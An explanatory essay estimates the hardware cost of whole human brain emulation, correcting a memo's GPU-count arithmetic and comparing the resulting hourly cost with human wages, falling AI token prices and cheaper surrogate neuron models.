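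Estimates of the hardware needed for brain emulation often overlook the connections between chips, according to a talk by Michael Andregg of the hardware company Fathom Radiant, summarised in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023). Andregg divided the hardware into memory, processors, and these connections, and put the price of networking equipment at ten dollars per gigabit per second.

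At that price, bandwidth looks affordable. If every arriving spike needed its own four-byte message, 170 trillion arrivals a second would require 5.4 million gigabits per second, or about $54 million of equipment, which is much less than the price of 20,000 H100s. The number of messages is a bigger problem. If the wiring were random, each of the 20,000 chips would have to contact all the others in every step, 10,000 times a second. Each chip would then send 200 million messages a second, each carrying only about 40 spikes.

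Most connections in a real brain are local, which reduces traffic between chips, and routing methods like the Fudan group's reduce it further. Chips can also communicate less often because a spike takes time to travel along an axon. If the shortest delay between neurons on different chips were one millisecond, the chips could exchange spikes a thousand times a second instead of ten thousand without changing the model's behavior. The Fudan model left these delays out, so it could not use this method.

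### The extra state that learning requires

The 16 bytes per synapse in the previous section are enough only for a brain model that cannot form lasting memories. Adding long-term plasticity, the slow changes in synaptic strength behind learning, means storing more numbers for each synapse. These include a trace of recent spikes, the local calcium level, which helps determine whether a synapse strengthens or weakens, and a record of whether a change has become permanent. djbinder allows another 16 bytes for them. At 32 bytes each, the synapses take up 5.4 petabytes, which would fill the fast memory of 68,000 H100s. The extra 16 bytes are a guess, because nobody yet knows the rules that govern long-term plasticity.

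Most learning rules add little arithmetic. One common rule strengthens a synapse when a spike arrives there just before the receiving neuron fires, so the program only has to apply it when there are spikes. At 100 operations per event, that takes about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Other changes take minutes or hours, so a program can update them once a second or less often.

Calcium is the exception, because its level rises and falls continuously. Updating it at every step would add about eight operations per synapse, roughly doubling the computation each synapse needs in a clock-driven simulation. At 100 updates a second, this adds 1.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, less than half of what the neurons use. At 1,000 updates a second, which might be necessary to capture how quickly calcium rises, it adds 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, more than four times as much as the rest of the event-driven simulation. Where calcium only decays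 between spikes, the program could use the same exponential shortcut as before.

### Storing numbers with fewer digits

A 32-bit number has about seven decimal digits of precision, and a 16-bit number has about three. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers doubles the speed of an H100's general-purpose circuits and halves the memory the numbers take up.

Three digits are enough for much of a synapse's state, because the brain's own noise would usually hide the rounding errors. But rounding can also erase small changes. Near 1, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.001 apart. If learning strengthened a synapse by 0.0004 a thousand times, its strength should rise from 1 to 1.4, but the computer would round each result back to 1.

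Voltages have the same problem. Around −65 millivolts, 16-bit numbers are spaced about 0.06 millivolts apart, so if a neuron's voltage were rising towards its threshold by 0.01 millivolts per step, rounding would erase each increase and the neuron would never fire. Storing the distance from the resting voltage would help, because 16-bit numbers are closer together near zero. djbinder accepts that voltages near the threshold and the running totals used in learning need higher precision.

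Lower precision saves only a modest amount of memory. The three basic quantities shrink from twelve bytes to six, but the four-byte address of the receiving neuron can't be shortened, so the basic record falls from 16 bytes to 10. If the 16 bytes of learning state stay at full precision, each synapse takes 26 bytes and the whole brain needs 4.4 petabytes, or 55,000 H100s. In the main estimate, djbinder assumes a larger reduction, to about 3.5 petabytes and 44,000 H100s, which would require storing some of the learning state at low precision too.

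### Deleting weak synapses

Once the program skips idle synapses, chips are needed mainly to hold data, and the surest way to reduce that data is to simulate fewer synapses. Many synapses are weak and a few are strong, so pruning deletes the weakest. djbinder suggests that it might be possible to delete 50% to 90% of all synapses, which would cut memory two- to tenfold, but notes that nobody has validated this for detailed brain simulations.

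The estimate uses less pruning than that. Going from 3.5 petabytes to 2 petabytes in the central case means deleting 43% of synapses, and going to 1 petabyte in the optimistic case means deleting 71%.

Pruning is less likely than event-driven simulation to leave the model intact. A neuron adds up thousands of inputs, and many weak ones can together decide whether it fires. Engineers usually retrain artificial networks after pruning to recover the lost performance. Retraining a pruned emulation would mean adjusting the person's remaining synapses until the behaviour looked right, which would bring it closer to a simulation that only matches the person's outputs. Weak synapses can also grow stronger with experience, so deleting them might remove some ways the person could have learned.

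Researchers could test some of this now by deleting progressively more synapses from a model built on the fruit fly's wiring map and seeing when its activity departs from the full model's. A good result in flies would not show that a human personality would survive similar deletions, but a bad one would be a strong warning.

### Where the 20,000-chip figure comes from

LessWrong's index of posts on emulation dates the memo to 28 April 2026. The memo is a link to a post on the blog Defenses in Depth, whose writers say in *Introducing Defenses in Depth* that they are on the biosecurity team at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. The username djbinder very probably belongs to Damon Binder. His MATS profile, *Damon Binder*, describes him as a senior researcher on that team who has a physics doctorate from Princeton and previously worked at the Future of Humanity Institute.

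The author acknowledges using Claude, Anthropic's language model, extensively for the estimates, and Claude wrote most of the appendix that derives the chip figures. That appendix needs to be checked line by line, though an expert in brain simulation might have written the same one.

The derivation starts from the detailed 2025 scenario and doubles its compute to allow for learning, giving 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It then applies the savings from event-driven simulation and 16-bit numbers, and adds pruning in two of the three cases. Memory capacity sets the number of chips in every case. The memo's chip counts are slightly lower than the memory divided by 80 gigabytes because the memo rounds down each time.

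| Case | Synapses deleted | Memory | H100s in the memo | H100s recomputed | Cost per hour at $2 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 71% | 1 PB | 10,000 | 12,500 | $25,000 |
| Central | 43% | 2 PB | 20,000 | 25,000 | $50,000 |
| Pessimistic | none | 3.5 PB | 40,000 | 44,000 | $88,000 |
| Learning state kept at 32 bits | none | 4.4 PB | not in its range | 55,000 | $110,000 |

The fourth row follows from a caveat in the memo's discussion of precision. It is the right row for anyone who thinks an emulation should keep all of a person's synapses and the full precision of their learning, and it lies outside the published range.

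The arithmetic contains a more serious error, though it doesn't change the conclusion. djbinder assumes that event-driven simulation typically cuts the work by a factor of 22, to about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The memo then halves this to 6 × 10¹⁷ because 16-bit numbers are faster, but divides by the H100's 16-bit speed, which already includes the speedup. Lower precision speeds up each operation without reducing the number of operations, so the halving counts the same saving twice. The corrected requirement is about 10,000 H100s, not 5,000, which is still well below the 25,000 needed for memory.

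These figures assume that the chips run at their peak speed. The separate parts (neurons, spike updates, one spike-based learning rule, and calcium at 100 updates a second) add up to about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. To supply that, 25,000 H100s would have to run at about 15% of their peak. The rough calculation for the Fudan simulation in the previous section gave 6%, and at that efficiency the arithmetic alone would take 60,000 chips. Better software could probably reach well over 6%, but nobody has run a model like this on tens of thousands of GPUs.

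Memory bandwidth is closer to being the limiting factor than the memo implies. Event-driven simulation cuts the data flow from 27 exabytes per second to about 11 petabytes per second at one spike per neuron per second. This assumes that each arriving spike requires reading a 32-byte record and writing it back. At peak bandwidth, 3,600 H100s could handle that flow. But by djbinder's figures, scattered reads and writes reach only 10% to 30% of a chip's peak, so the simulation would need 12,000 to 36,000 H100s. At three spikes per neuron per second, it would need 36,000 to 109,000.

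Pruning reduces this traffic in proportion, so memory capacity is the limit if neurons average about one spike a second and programmers arrange the data well. If neurons fire more often, or the data is more scattered, reading speed becomes the limit again and the emulation costs more than the memo's pessimistic case.

### Hardware built for spikes or for memory

Ordinary GPUs are poorly suited to this work, and specialised hardware might cost less for the same model. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that memory capacity and the connections between chips have replaced processing power as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulating mammalian brains. They recommend developing computer designs that overcome both. djbinder's estimate includes no saving from specialised hardware.

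Neuromorphic chips keep small amounts of memory next to many simple processors, which work only when a spike arrives. In effect, they do event-driven simulation in hardware. Intel's Loihi 2 is one of the best known. In 2024 Intel combined 1,152 of these chips into a research machine called Hala Point, which can hold up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses and draws at most 2,600 watts.

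It would take 75 Hala Point machines to hold a human brain's neurons, but about 1,330 to hold its synapses. Those 1,330 machines contain 1.5 million chips and would draw about 3.5 megawatts, compared with 17.5 megawatts for 25,000 H100s at 700 watts each. But a synapse on Loihi 2 takes up far less memory than the 26 to 32 bytes allowed above, so the two systems would not be running the same model. Intel's headline energy-efficiency figures for Hala Point also come from conventional artificial neural networks, not brain models.

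A test on a real brain's wiring suggests a lower capacity. In 2025 a team at Sandia National Laboratories, including Wang and Aimone, ran the fruit fly's wiring map of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses on 12 Loihi 2 chips. The simulation ran orders of magnitude faster than on conventional hardware, and its advantage grew when the neurons fired less often. The test used simple neurons, and its result gives no information about learning.

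The fly brain simulation fit about 4 million synapses on each chip, compared with the 110 million or so implied by Hala Point's specification. It fit fewer because real brains have very uneven wiring, and the chip limits how many connections each of its small processing cores can send and receive. At the fly's density, a human brain would need about 40 million chips. Better software might pack the synapses more tightly, but the fly result shows that a machine's advertised number of synapses doesn't reliably indicate the size of brain it can hold.

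SpiNNaker 2, developed by groups in Manchester and Dresden, is more flexible. Each chip has 152 small general-purpose processors, with about 2 gigabytes of ordinary memory alongside. Programmers can give the processors new equations, which is useful while nobody knows the right learning rules. Storing 3.5 petabytes would take about 1.75 million chips. The machine that Sandia installed in 2025 can hold an estimated 150 to 180 million neurons, roughly a five-hundredth of the number in a human brain. That estimate assumes simple neurons and does not measure how fast the machine would run the detailed model.

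Wafer-scale chips, by contrast, have high memory bandwidth but little capacity. Cerebras makes a single processor from nearly a whole silicon wafer, which would normally be cut into many chips. Its third-generation version has 44 gigabytes of very fast memory on the silicon itself and can read it at 21 petabytes per second. About 1,300 of them could read every synapse 10,000 times a second, as the clock-driven program requires, whereas that would take millions of H100s. However, holding even the 2.7-petabyte model without learning would take 62,000 wafers. Cerebras designed the chip mainly for AI models, which need much less memory.

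The simplest improvement is to use GPUs with more memory. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra has 288 gigabytes, 3.6 times as much as the H100, so about 12,000 of them could hold 3.5 petabytes. Each newer chip costs more, so switching saves money only if the price per gigabyte falls. H100-equivalents are an awkward unit for emulation because analysts usually convert newer chips into H100s by their speed on AI work. An emulation needs the chips for their memory, which may have grown much more or less than their speed.

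An emulation might run more cheaply on a machine that nobody currently sells, designed for scattered memory access, with a lot of slower, cheaper memory and a fast network. An H100 can read its whole memory about 37 times a second, while an event-driven simulation at one spike per neuron per second reads each synapse's record only once in that time. Most of the H100's memory bandwidth would be idle if the reads were sequential, although scattered reads use up much of the spare capacity. The saving is limited because, even if memory were free, the neuron equations would need about 2,300 H100s' worth of arithmetic, which costs $4,600 an hour at the same rental price.

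## The overhead measured against human wages and against AI prices

An emulation's overhead depends on what it competes with. At $40,000 an hour, it costs about 200 times as much as a senior professional and thousands of times as much as an AI system that can do the same job.

Suppose the chips for one emulation cost c dollars an hour and run it s times as fast as a living brain. A task that would take the person H hours then takes H/s hours of chip time. If the alternative does the task equally well for A dollars,

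overhead = (c × H) ÷ (s × A).

The ratio includes only running costs. Developers also pay once to scan a brain and fit a model to it, or to train an AI model, but they can spread those costs over many copies. The ratio is undefined for work that only emulations or only AI can do. If no AI can do a task at any price, an emulation competes only with people.

### The same person on a salary

djbinder compares the emulation with a senior knowledge worker who costs $200 an hour. At the speed of a living brain, the emulation does one hour of that person's work in an hour, so its overhead is 200. djbinder also thinks the same 20,000 chips could run it up to five times faster, because the developer rents them for their memory and their arithmetic circuits would otherwise be mostly idle. An hour of work would then cost $8,000, and the overhead would fall to 40.

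That lower figure is hard to reach. At five times brain speed, the chips have 20 microseconds for each 0.1-millisecond step, and the neuron equations alone take 11 microseconds even if every chip runs at its peak. The Fudan group's simulation probably used about 6% of its chips' peak. Reading memory is a tighter limit. At one spike a second, the pruned model needs the memory bandwidth of roughly 7,000 to 21,000 H100s at brain speed, depending on how scattered the data is. Five times the speed takes five times the bandwidth, so the developer would have to rent 34,000 to 103,000 chips, and an hour of the emulation's work would cost $14,000 to $41,000. A realistic overhead against this salary is therefore about 70 to 200. An emulation that keeps all of the person's synapses and the full precision of their learning would cost $110,000 an hour at brain speed, an overhead of 550.

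The overhead depends as much on the salary used for comparison as on the emulation's speed. At brain speed, it is a factor of 400 to 800 compared with an engineer who earns $50 to $100 an hour, but only 40 compared with a specialist who charges $1,000 an hour.

Sleep could also raise the overhead. An employer pays a person only for the hours worked, but an emulated brain that needs sleep occupies its chips around the clock. If it does eight hours of useful work a day, each of those hours costs $120,000 and the overhead triples to 600. The operator could instead restore a saved, rested copy every morning, but that copy would not remember the previous day's work.

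Human wages are a poor benchmark for the cost of emulation when a plan needs more of one particular person. A government can hire a trusted judge for $200 an hour, but it cannot hire fifty copies of her at any wage. Human labor can't substitute for the emulations here, so their owner has to decide whether fifty of them are worth $2 million an hour.

### A memo bought by the token

AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of text that is usually a word or part of one. djbinder estimates that a 2,000-word memo takes about 3,000 output tokens. At $10 to $30 per million tokens, the usual range for the strongest models when djbinder wrote, the memo costs 3 to 9 cents. An emulated person who took three hours to write it would cost $120,000, or 1.3 to 4 million times as much. djbinder rounds this to a million.

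The comparison includes the cost of three hours of thinking for the emulated person but only the cost of the finished text for the AI system. A model that writes a good memo also reads documents, reasons at length, and revises its drafts, and the customer pays for the tokens used in those steps too. With more realistic token counts, the gap is much smaller.

List prices have probably changed little since djbinder wrote. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked models' posted prices monthly and found that models already on sale cost almost exactly the same in July 2026 as in January. So $10 to $30 is probably still a fair range in autumn 2026. If the model uses a hundred tokens for every one in the finished memo, the memo costs $3 to $9, and the emulation's overhead falls to between 13,000 and 40,000.

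The hundredfold allowance is a guess, but three estimates of what it costs to have AI do an hour's worth of human work give similar answers. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that debugging that takes a software engineer an hour costs $50 to $100 when the engineer does it and $1 to $10 when OpenAI's GPT-5 does. An hour of emulation costs 4,000 to 40,000 times as much as having GPT-5 do that debugging.

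Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, uses the evaluation group METR's time horizon measure. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes in half of its attempts. On tasks of that length, the best models cost roughly 3% as much as a person. For a person who costs $200 an hour, that is $6 per hour of human work, and the emulation costs about 6,700 times as much.

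The third comparison is in chip time. A Substack commentator estimates in *Compute as People* that one H100 can do an hour of expert work in half an hour, on tasks that models can already do. An emulation uses 20,000 chip-hours for the same hour of work, 40,000 times as much. This comparison has the advantage of not depending on the rental price of a chip.

All three estimates cover only work that models can already do, and they leave out the cost of checking it. A model fails half the time at its 50% time horizon, so someone has to review its output. If a $200-an-hour reviewer spends ten minutes on each hour's worth of AI output, the review costs $33, several times what the AI costs. This raises the cost of the AI's work to about $39 an hour and lowers the emulation's overhead to about 1,000. That figure assumes nobody has to check the emulated person's work, which is part of what supporters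 of emulation hope to gain. Checking it too would hardly change the overhead, since it would add only $33 to the emulation's $40,000 an hour.

Very short tasks raise the ratio. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent OpenAI model, can score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a PhD-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology, for $0.0004 per question. One second of emulation costs $11, enough to buy about 28,000 of those answers. An emulated scientist who spent ten minutes on a question would cost about 17 million times as much as the model. This ratio is a poor guide to the overhead on real jobs, because exam questions suit AI systems unusually well and few employers pay people to answer them.

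### The AI instances the same chips could run

The third comparison is in chips rather than money. djbinder assumes that one running copy, or instance, of a frontier model needs 8 to 16 H100s, so the 20,000 chips for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 instances at once. If the leading models of 2028 to 2030 need 100 chips each, the number falls to 200.

Counting one AI instance as one human worker understates how much work the chips could do, because an instance that writes 50 tokens a second finishes the memo's 3,000 tokens in a minute. Chips can also work on many requests at the same time. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of AI agents (models that work through a task in many steps) on today's most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Dividing the estimate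 for the most capable models by the 100 million or so H100-equivalents that djbinder expects the world to have by the end of 2027 gives very roughly a tenth of an agent to several agents per chip. The 20,000 chips would then run anything from 2,000 agents to many tens of thousands.

Two thousand instances are also worth less than two thousand colleagues. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and many tasks don't divide into two thousand parts. An organisation that needs one excellent decision might get little from the extra instances. Copies of one emulated person would have the same drawback, but at these prices few people could afford many of them.

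H100-equivalents also distort the comparison because they measure arithmetic speed and not memory. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. Newer chips are therefore almost twice as good at running agents as their arithmetic speed suggests. Nobody has measured whether they are also that much better at running brain emulations.

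### Why the gap moves

All of these ratios belong to 2026. If the cost of doing a given task with AI falls by a factor a each year, and the cost of doing it with an emulation falls by a factor e, then

next year's overhead = this year's overhead × (a ÷ e).

If AI becomes five times cheaper in a year and emulations become 1.4 times cheaper, the overhead measured against AI prices grows about 3.6-fold. Measured against a constant human salary, the overhead shrinks by the same factor as the price of emulations, which is 1.4 in this example.

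Better chips make both AI and emulations cheaper, so much of their effect on the cost gap cancels out. The gap widens mostly because of progress that emulations don't share, such as better training and smaller models that do the work of larger ones. Brain simulation software can improve too. But it must keep reproducing the same brain, which limits how much developers can change it, while AI developers can replace the whole model every few months.

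The right value of a is the one for a fixed level of ability, because an emulated person does not get smarter each year. Analysts disagree widely about that value. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, standard tests for comparing models, that cover mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, by 66% a quarter, and two years later was falling by 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance before competition brings the price down.

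Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, used a similar method on prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and found that they fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They counted the tokens each model used to finish a benchmark, because newer models often charge less per token but use many more of them. They tried to remove the effect of profit margins by looking at open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so sellers of the same model have to compete on price. After also dividing out cheaper hardware, they attributed the remaining fall of about 3-fold a year to better algorithms. This is close to the part of a that emulations don't share, so it implies a gap that triples every year.

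Zhu found a much slower decline by asking a different question. Zhu combined 21,024 posted prices with a capability score for each model, estimated from thousands of benchmark results, and fitted the equation

log(price) = constant + β × capability + month effect.

The month effects show that the price of a fixed capability fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026. The estimated annual fall ranged from 1.4-fold to 2.4-fold, depending on how Zhu handled errors in the capability scores and which benchmarks went into them. The whole decline came from new, more capable models that sold at about the same price as older ones. The price did not fall in the first seven months of 2026.

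Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports a similar pace within market tiers, with token prices halving every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones. Newer models in a tier are usually better than older ones, so the price of a given level of ability may have fallen faster.

Zhu's index averages prices over everything on sale, while Roodman and Gundlach track the cheapest model that can reach a given score. An employer choosing between an emulation and an AI system would also take the cheapest system that could do the job, so the faster price declines in Roodman and Gundlach are, in principle, more relevant to the overhead. However, their figures come mostly from test questions. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of completed tasks, though the data were thin, with token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026.

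Older figures from Epoch AI show faster price declines but are a weaker guide. In data up to early 2025, the price per token for a fixed benchmark score fell 9- to 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The analysts left out models that reason at length, which are now the strongest kind and use the most tokens. They also warned that companies may accidentally train models on benchmark questions, which makes cheap models look better than they are.

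The next table combines these estimates with a hardware trend that makes emulations 1.4 times cheaper a year.

| Evidence | AI becomes cheaper each year by | Overhead multiplies each year by | After three years by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, all models on sale | 1.4 to 2.4 | 1.0 to 1.7 | 1 to 5 |
| Du, two market tiers | 1.6 to 1.9 | 1.1 to 1.3 | 1.4 to 2.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, cheapest way to a fixed score | 5 to 10 | 3.5 to 7 | 44 to 350 |
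| Roodman, cheapest way to a fixed score | 13 | 9 | 780 |

On these estimates, an overhead of 10,000 today would be between 10,000 and 8 million in three years, so none of them narrows the gap. The top of the range is doubtful because prices for a given level of ability fall more slowly as that level gets older, and because AI companies may be selling below cost. Nils H. Lehr, a reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's summary, objects that investors are covering large losses at these companies, so falling prices partly reflect subsidies.

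By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models are bigger and reason for longer. Epoch AI similarly attributes rising costs on harder tasks to the greater number of steps they take, each of which uses tokens. Yet Redwood found that the cost of AI relative to human labour has not risen for tasks at the limit of what models can do, because those tasks have grown longer as costs have risen.

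These findings suggest that the overhead of a human emulation on any one kind of work rises as AI improves. Before AI can do the work, the emulation competes with people, and its overhead is about 70 to 200. When a model first manages the work, it does so for perhaps 3% of the human price, which raises the emulation's overhead into the thousands. The overhead then grows as the AI price falls. The emulation's disadvantage is therefore smallest on tasks that AI cannot yet do, and developers keep reducing the number of those tasks.

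### How long hardware alone would take to reach a human wage

To match a $200 wage, the cost of an emulation at brain speed would have to halve 5.3 times if the overhead is 40, djbinder's optimistic figure, or 7.6 times if it is 200. The number of halvings is the base-2 logarithm of the overhead.

The time this takes depends on how fast chips become cheaper for the same performance. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a finding by Hobbhahn and colleagues that the performance per dollar of GPUs used in machine learning doubled about every two years, or 1.4-fold a year. The long-run record is similar. Roodman and Bye write that AI has become cheaper six times faster than computing did. If they mean the rate of exponential decline, as their other comparisons suggest, computing became cheaper by about 1.5-fold a year. Their series for computing ends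 in 2001, according to Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing*.

Low-precision number formats gave machine learning up to another tenfold gain. The same gain should not be expected for an emulation, because djbinder's estimate already uses 16-bit numbers and some of the model's quantities need higher precision.

| Cost of one hour of emulated work | Overhead against $200 | Halvings needed | Years, if cost halves every 2 years | Years, if it halves every 4 |
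|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4,600 (arithmetic only, with free memory) | 23 | 4.5 | 9 | 18 |
| $8,000 (five times brain speed) | 40 | 5.3 | 11 | 21 |
| $40,000 (djbinder's central case) | 200 | 7.6 | 15 | 31 |
| $110,000 (every synapse, full precision) | 550 | 9.1 | 18 | 36 |

At the two-year pace, djbinder's central case reaches a $200 wage in about 2041. The four-year column is an illustration, not a measured trend, but there are reasons to take it seriously. Hobbhahn and colleagues measured the trend for arithmetic, but most of an emulation's cost is memory, and the speed of chips has improved faster than that of their memory. Li and Bye treat high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory on these chips, as the component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. Anyone running an emulation would have to bid for it against companies that run AI agents.

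Rental prices may not follow the hardware trend either. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for AI tokens is growing much faster than the supply of computing capacity. If chip owners can charge more each year for the same chip, emulation stays expensive even as new chips improve. A shortage would leave the cost of emulations relative to AI about the same, since both run on chips, but it would make emulations more expensive relative to human workers.

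The wage may fall below $200. By the time better hardware brings the cost of an emulation down to $200 an hour, AI systems may do much of the same work for a few dollars an hour, and employers would have little reason to pay a person or an emulation $200 for it. A wealthy government or a well-funded laboratory could afford emulations at that price, but they would still cost far more than AI.

Brain models that need fewer chips could move these dates much more than any plausible change in the hardware trend. Any tenfold cut in the number of chips is equivalent to 3.3 halvings, or nearly seven years of hardware progress at the two-year pace. A 200-fold cut would immediately bring the cost in the central case down to a human wage.

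## Replacing the brain model with a cheaper one, and whether human motives would survive

At $2 per chip-hour, an emulation that costs no more than a $200-an-hour professional can run on at most 100 H100s. Those chips hold 8 terabytes of fast memory, less than half a bit for each of the brain's 170 trillion synapses. Even one byte per synapse would require about 2,100 chips and cost more than $4,000 an hour. To match the professional's wage on today's chips, a developer would have to stop simulating individual synapses and run something else that behaves like the brain. That replacement would copy less of the person, so it might not keep the motives the plan was meant to copy.

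### How little compute the brain's abilities might take

The best-known estimate of the computing power a brain-like machine needs is far below what simulating a brain would take. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for a 2020 study, which he summarised in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*. He thinks a computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could probably match the human brain at any task with the right software. He puts the chance that this would take more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%.

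Carlsmith gives most weight to an estimate based on the number of signals that pass between cells. The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times per second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes reach synapses every second. He allows 1 to 100 operations for each spike that reaches a synapse, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He also allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for determining when it fires, which gives the same range across all neurons. His best guess is that learning and the brain's other signalling mechanisms don't add much to the total.

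An emulation that needed only 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would require the arithmetic throughput of 15 H100s, which would cost $30 an hour. That is less than the professional it copied would cost, but about five times the $6 cost of an hour of AI work, based on Redwood's figures.

Carlsmith estimates how much compute would be enough for some system to do the tasks, and he says that the system's internal dynamics need not resemble the brain's. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge to learn how many would be enough for a new one. His estimate therefore doesn't show that a faithful copy of the brain could run on that little compute.

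He also counts only arithmetic and leaves out memory. Fifteen H100s hold 1.2 terabytes, or one bit for every 18 synapses. A copy of that size would have to store everything that makes the person who they are far more compactly, and nobody knows whether that is possible. The estimate still suggests that much of the work in a detailed brain simulation isn't needed for thinking, because it is about 14,000 times lower than the clock-driven total in the 2025 scenario and about 320 times lower than the event-driven one.

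### Simpler equations for the same neurons

The mildest shortcut keeps all of the person's neurons and synapses but models them with simpler equations. djbinder roughly estimates that a point neuron needs about a hundredth of the arithmetic of a neuron model that captures processing in the dendrites. The simplest synapse model adds one number to the receiving neuron's total when a spike arrives. If neurons fire once a second, simulating a human brain this way needs about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, close to Carlsmith's central estimate.

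The price falls much less, because the program still has to store the synapses. With two bytes for each synapse's strength and four for the address of the receiving neuron, they take up about a petabyte. That fills the memory of 12,750 H100s, which cost about $25,500 an hour, or nearly 130 times the professional's wage. No memory is left for the extra state that learning requires.

Modellers can tune such neurons to electrical recordings of single cells. Zanichelli and colleagues report that networks of them, built on the fruit fly's wiring, have correctly predicted neural responses and the function of circuits involved in feeding and grooming. This is encouraging evidence that a wiring map can carry much of the information that matters. But these behaviours are simple and brief, and we can learn little from these models about how much the dendrites of a human cortical neuron contribute to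 a person's thinking.

### Networks fitted to single neurons

A developer who thinks dendrites matter could train a neural network to reproduce the output of a detailed neuron model. Beniaguev, Segev and London did this for a layer 5 pyramidal cell, a large neuron in the cortex, in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020). They simulated the cell in detail under many patterns of input, then trained a network to predict its output from the same input. The network needed seven layers to match the simulated cell accurately.

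NMDA receptors, which respond more strongly to a signal when the membrane around them is already active, account for most of that complexity. *Functional Connectome* (2022) recounts that a much smaller network with a single hidden layer can mimic the cell once modellers remove these receptors. *Single Biological Neurons as Temporally Precise Spatio-Temporal Pattern Recognizers* (2023) reports a similar result for a cell with its full dendritic tree but simpler synapses. The compute needed to replace a neuron model can therefore depend heavily on whether that model includes NMDA receptors.

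Fitted networks need much less compute than the simulations they replace. Jim Davies, a scientist who hopes to model human minds on computers, wrote in the magazine *Nautilus* that Beniaguev's network is about 2,000 times faster to compute than the equations behind it. But those equations describe the cell in far more detail than the five-compartment neuron in the 2025 scenario. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, the seven-layer network has 9.2 million parameters. If a program uses each parameter once per millisecond, for one multiplication and one addition, the network needs about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, some 5,000 times as much as the five-compartment neuron. A brain with one such network for each of its 86 billion neurons would need about 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which agrees with Carlsmith's remark that Beniaguev's result could imply about 10²¹.

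Later networks are far smaller. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) introduced the ELM neuron, which matches the spikes of a detailed model of a layer 5 cell to the millisecond with only a few thousand parameters. Its components are loosely modelled on the parts of a real neuron, so it has less to learn from data. By the same rough count, a version with 5,000 parameters needs about 10⁷ FLOP/s, three times as much as the five-compartment neuron and about a thirty-fifth as much as a 500-compartment neuron. Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, where many are much simpler than a layer 5 cell, so an emulation could use the ELM design for a minority of cells.

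Researchers have also begun to build circuits from such stand-ins. In *Ultrafast simulation of large-scale neocortical microcircuitry with biophysically realistic neurons*, Oláh, Pedersen and Rowan (2022) trained several types of network to replace detailed models of cortical neurons and simulate circuits faster. In a commentary on their work, *A faster way to model neuronal circuitry*, Davison and Appukuttan (2022) judged that the approach could lead to efficient large-scale models.

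The layer 5 networks learned from simulated cells, so any mistake in the simulation would carry over to them. Carlsmith notes that nobody can reliably measure how a neuron turns its inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving, so checking the networks against real neurons is difficult. Each neuron also has its own shape and mix of channels, so a developer would need to infer the right settings for billions of cells from a scan. Zanichelli and colleagues count inferring function from structure among the field's unsolved problems.

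Even a perfect fitted neuron model would leave most of an emulation's cost in place, because the synapses would still need just as much memory.

### Replacing whole regions

A network that replaced an entire brain region could save memory as well, because it wouldn't need to store the region's synapses. It would receive the spikes that normally enter the region and produce the spikes that normally leave it.

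Recordings from living brains cannot provide the training data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that microscopes can follow about a million neurons in a mouse, roughly 1% of its brain, but usually too slowly to detect individual spikes. Electrodes can detect spikes but typically record from a few thousand neurons at most. In people, researchers record only from tiny volumes of the brain during clinical treatment.

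An emulation could provide the data, because the computer calculates every spike anyway. If each neuron fires once a second on average, running the emulation for an hour at brain speed produces about 3 × 10¹⁴ spikes and costs $40,000. However, the developer must first build and pay for the expensive emulation, so region-by-region replacement could make later copies cheaper, but not the first one.

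The demonstrations so far are small. *Functional Connectome* tested how well an artificial network could learn to perform the same mapping as separate artificial networks that had some brain-like features. It then repeated the test on a more realistic model of circuits around the hippocampus, which helps to form memories. In both tests, the original and the copy were computer programs.

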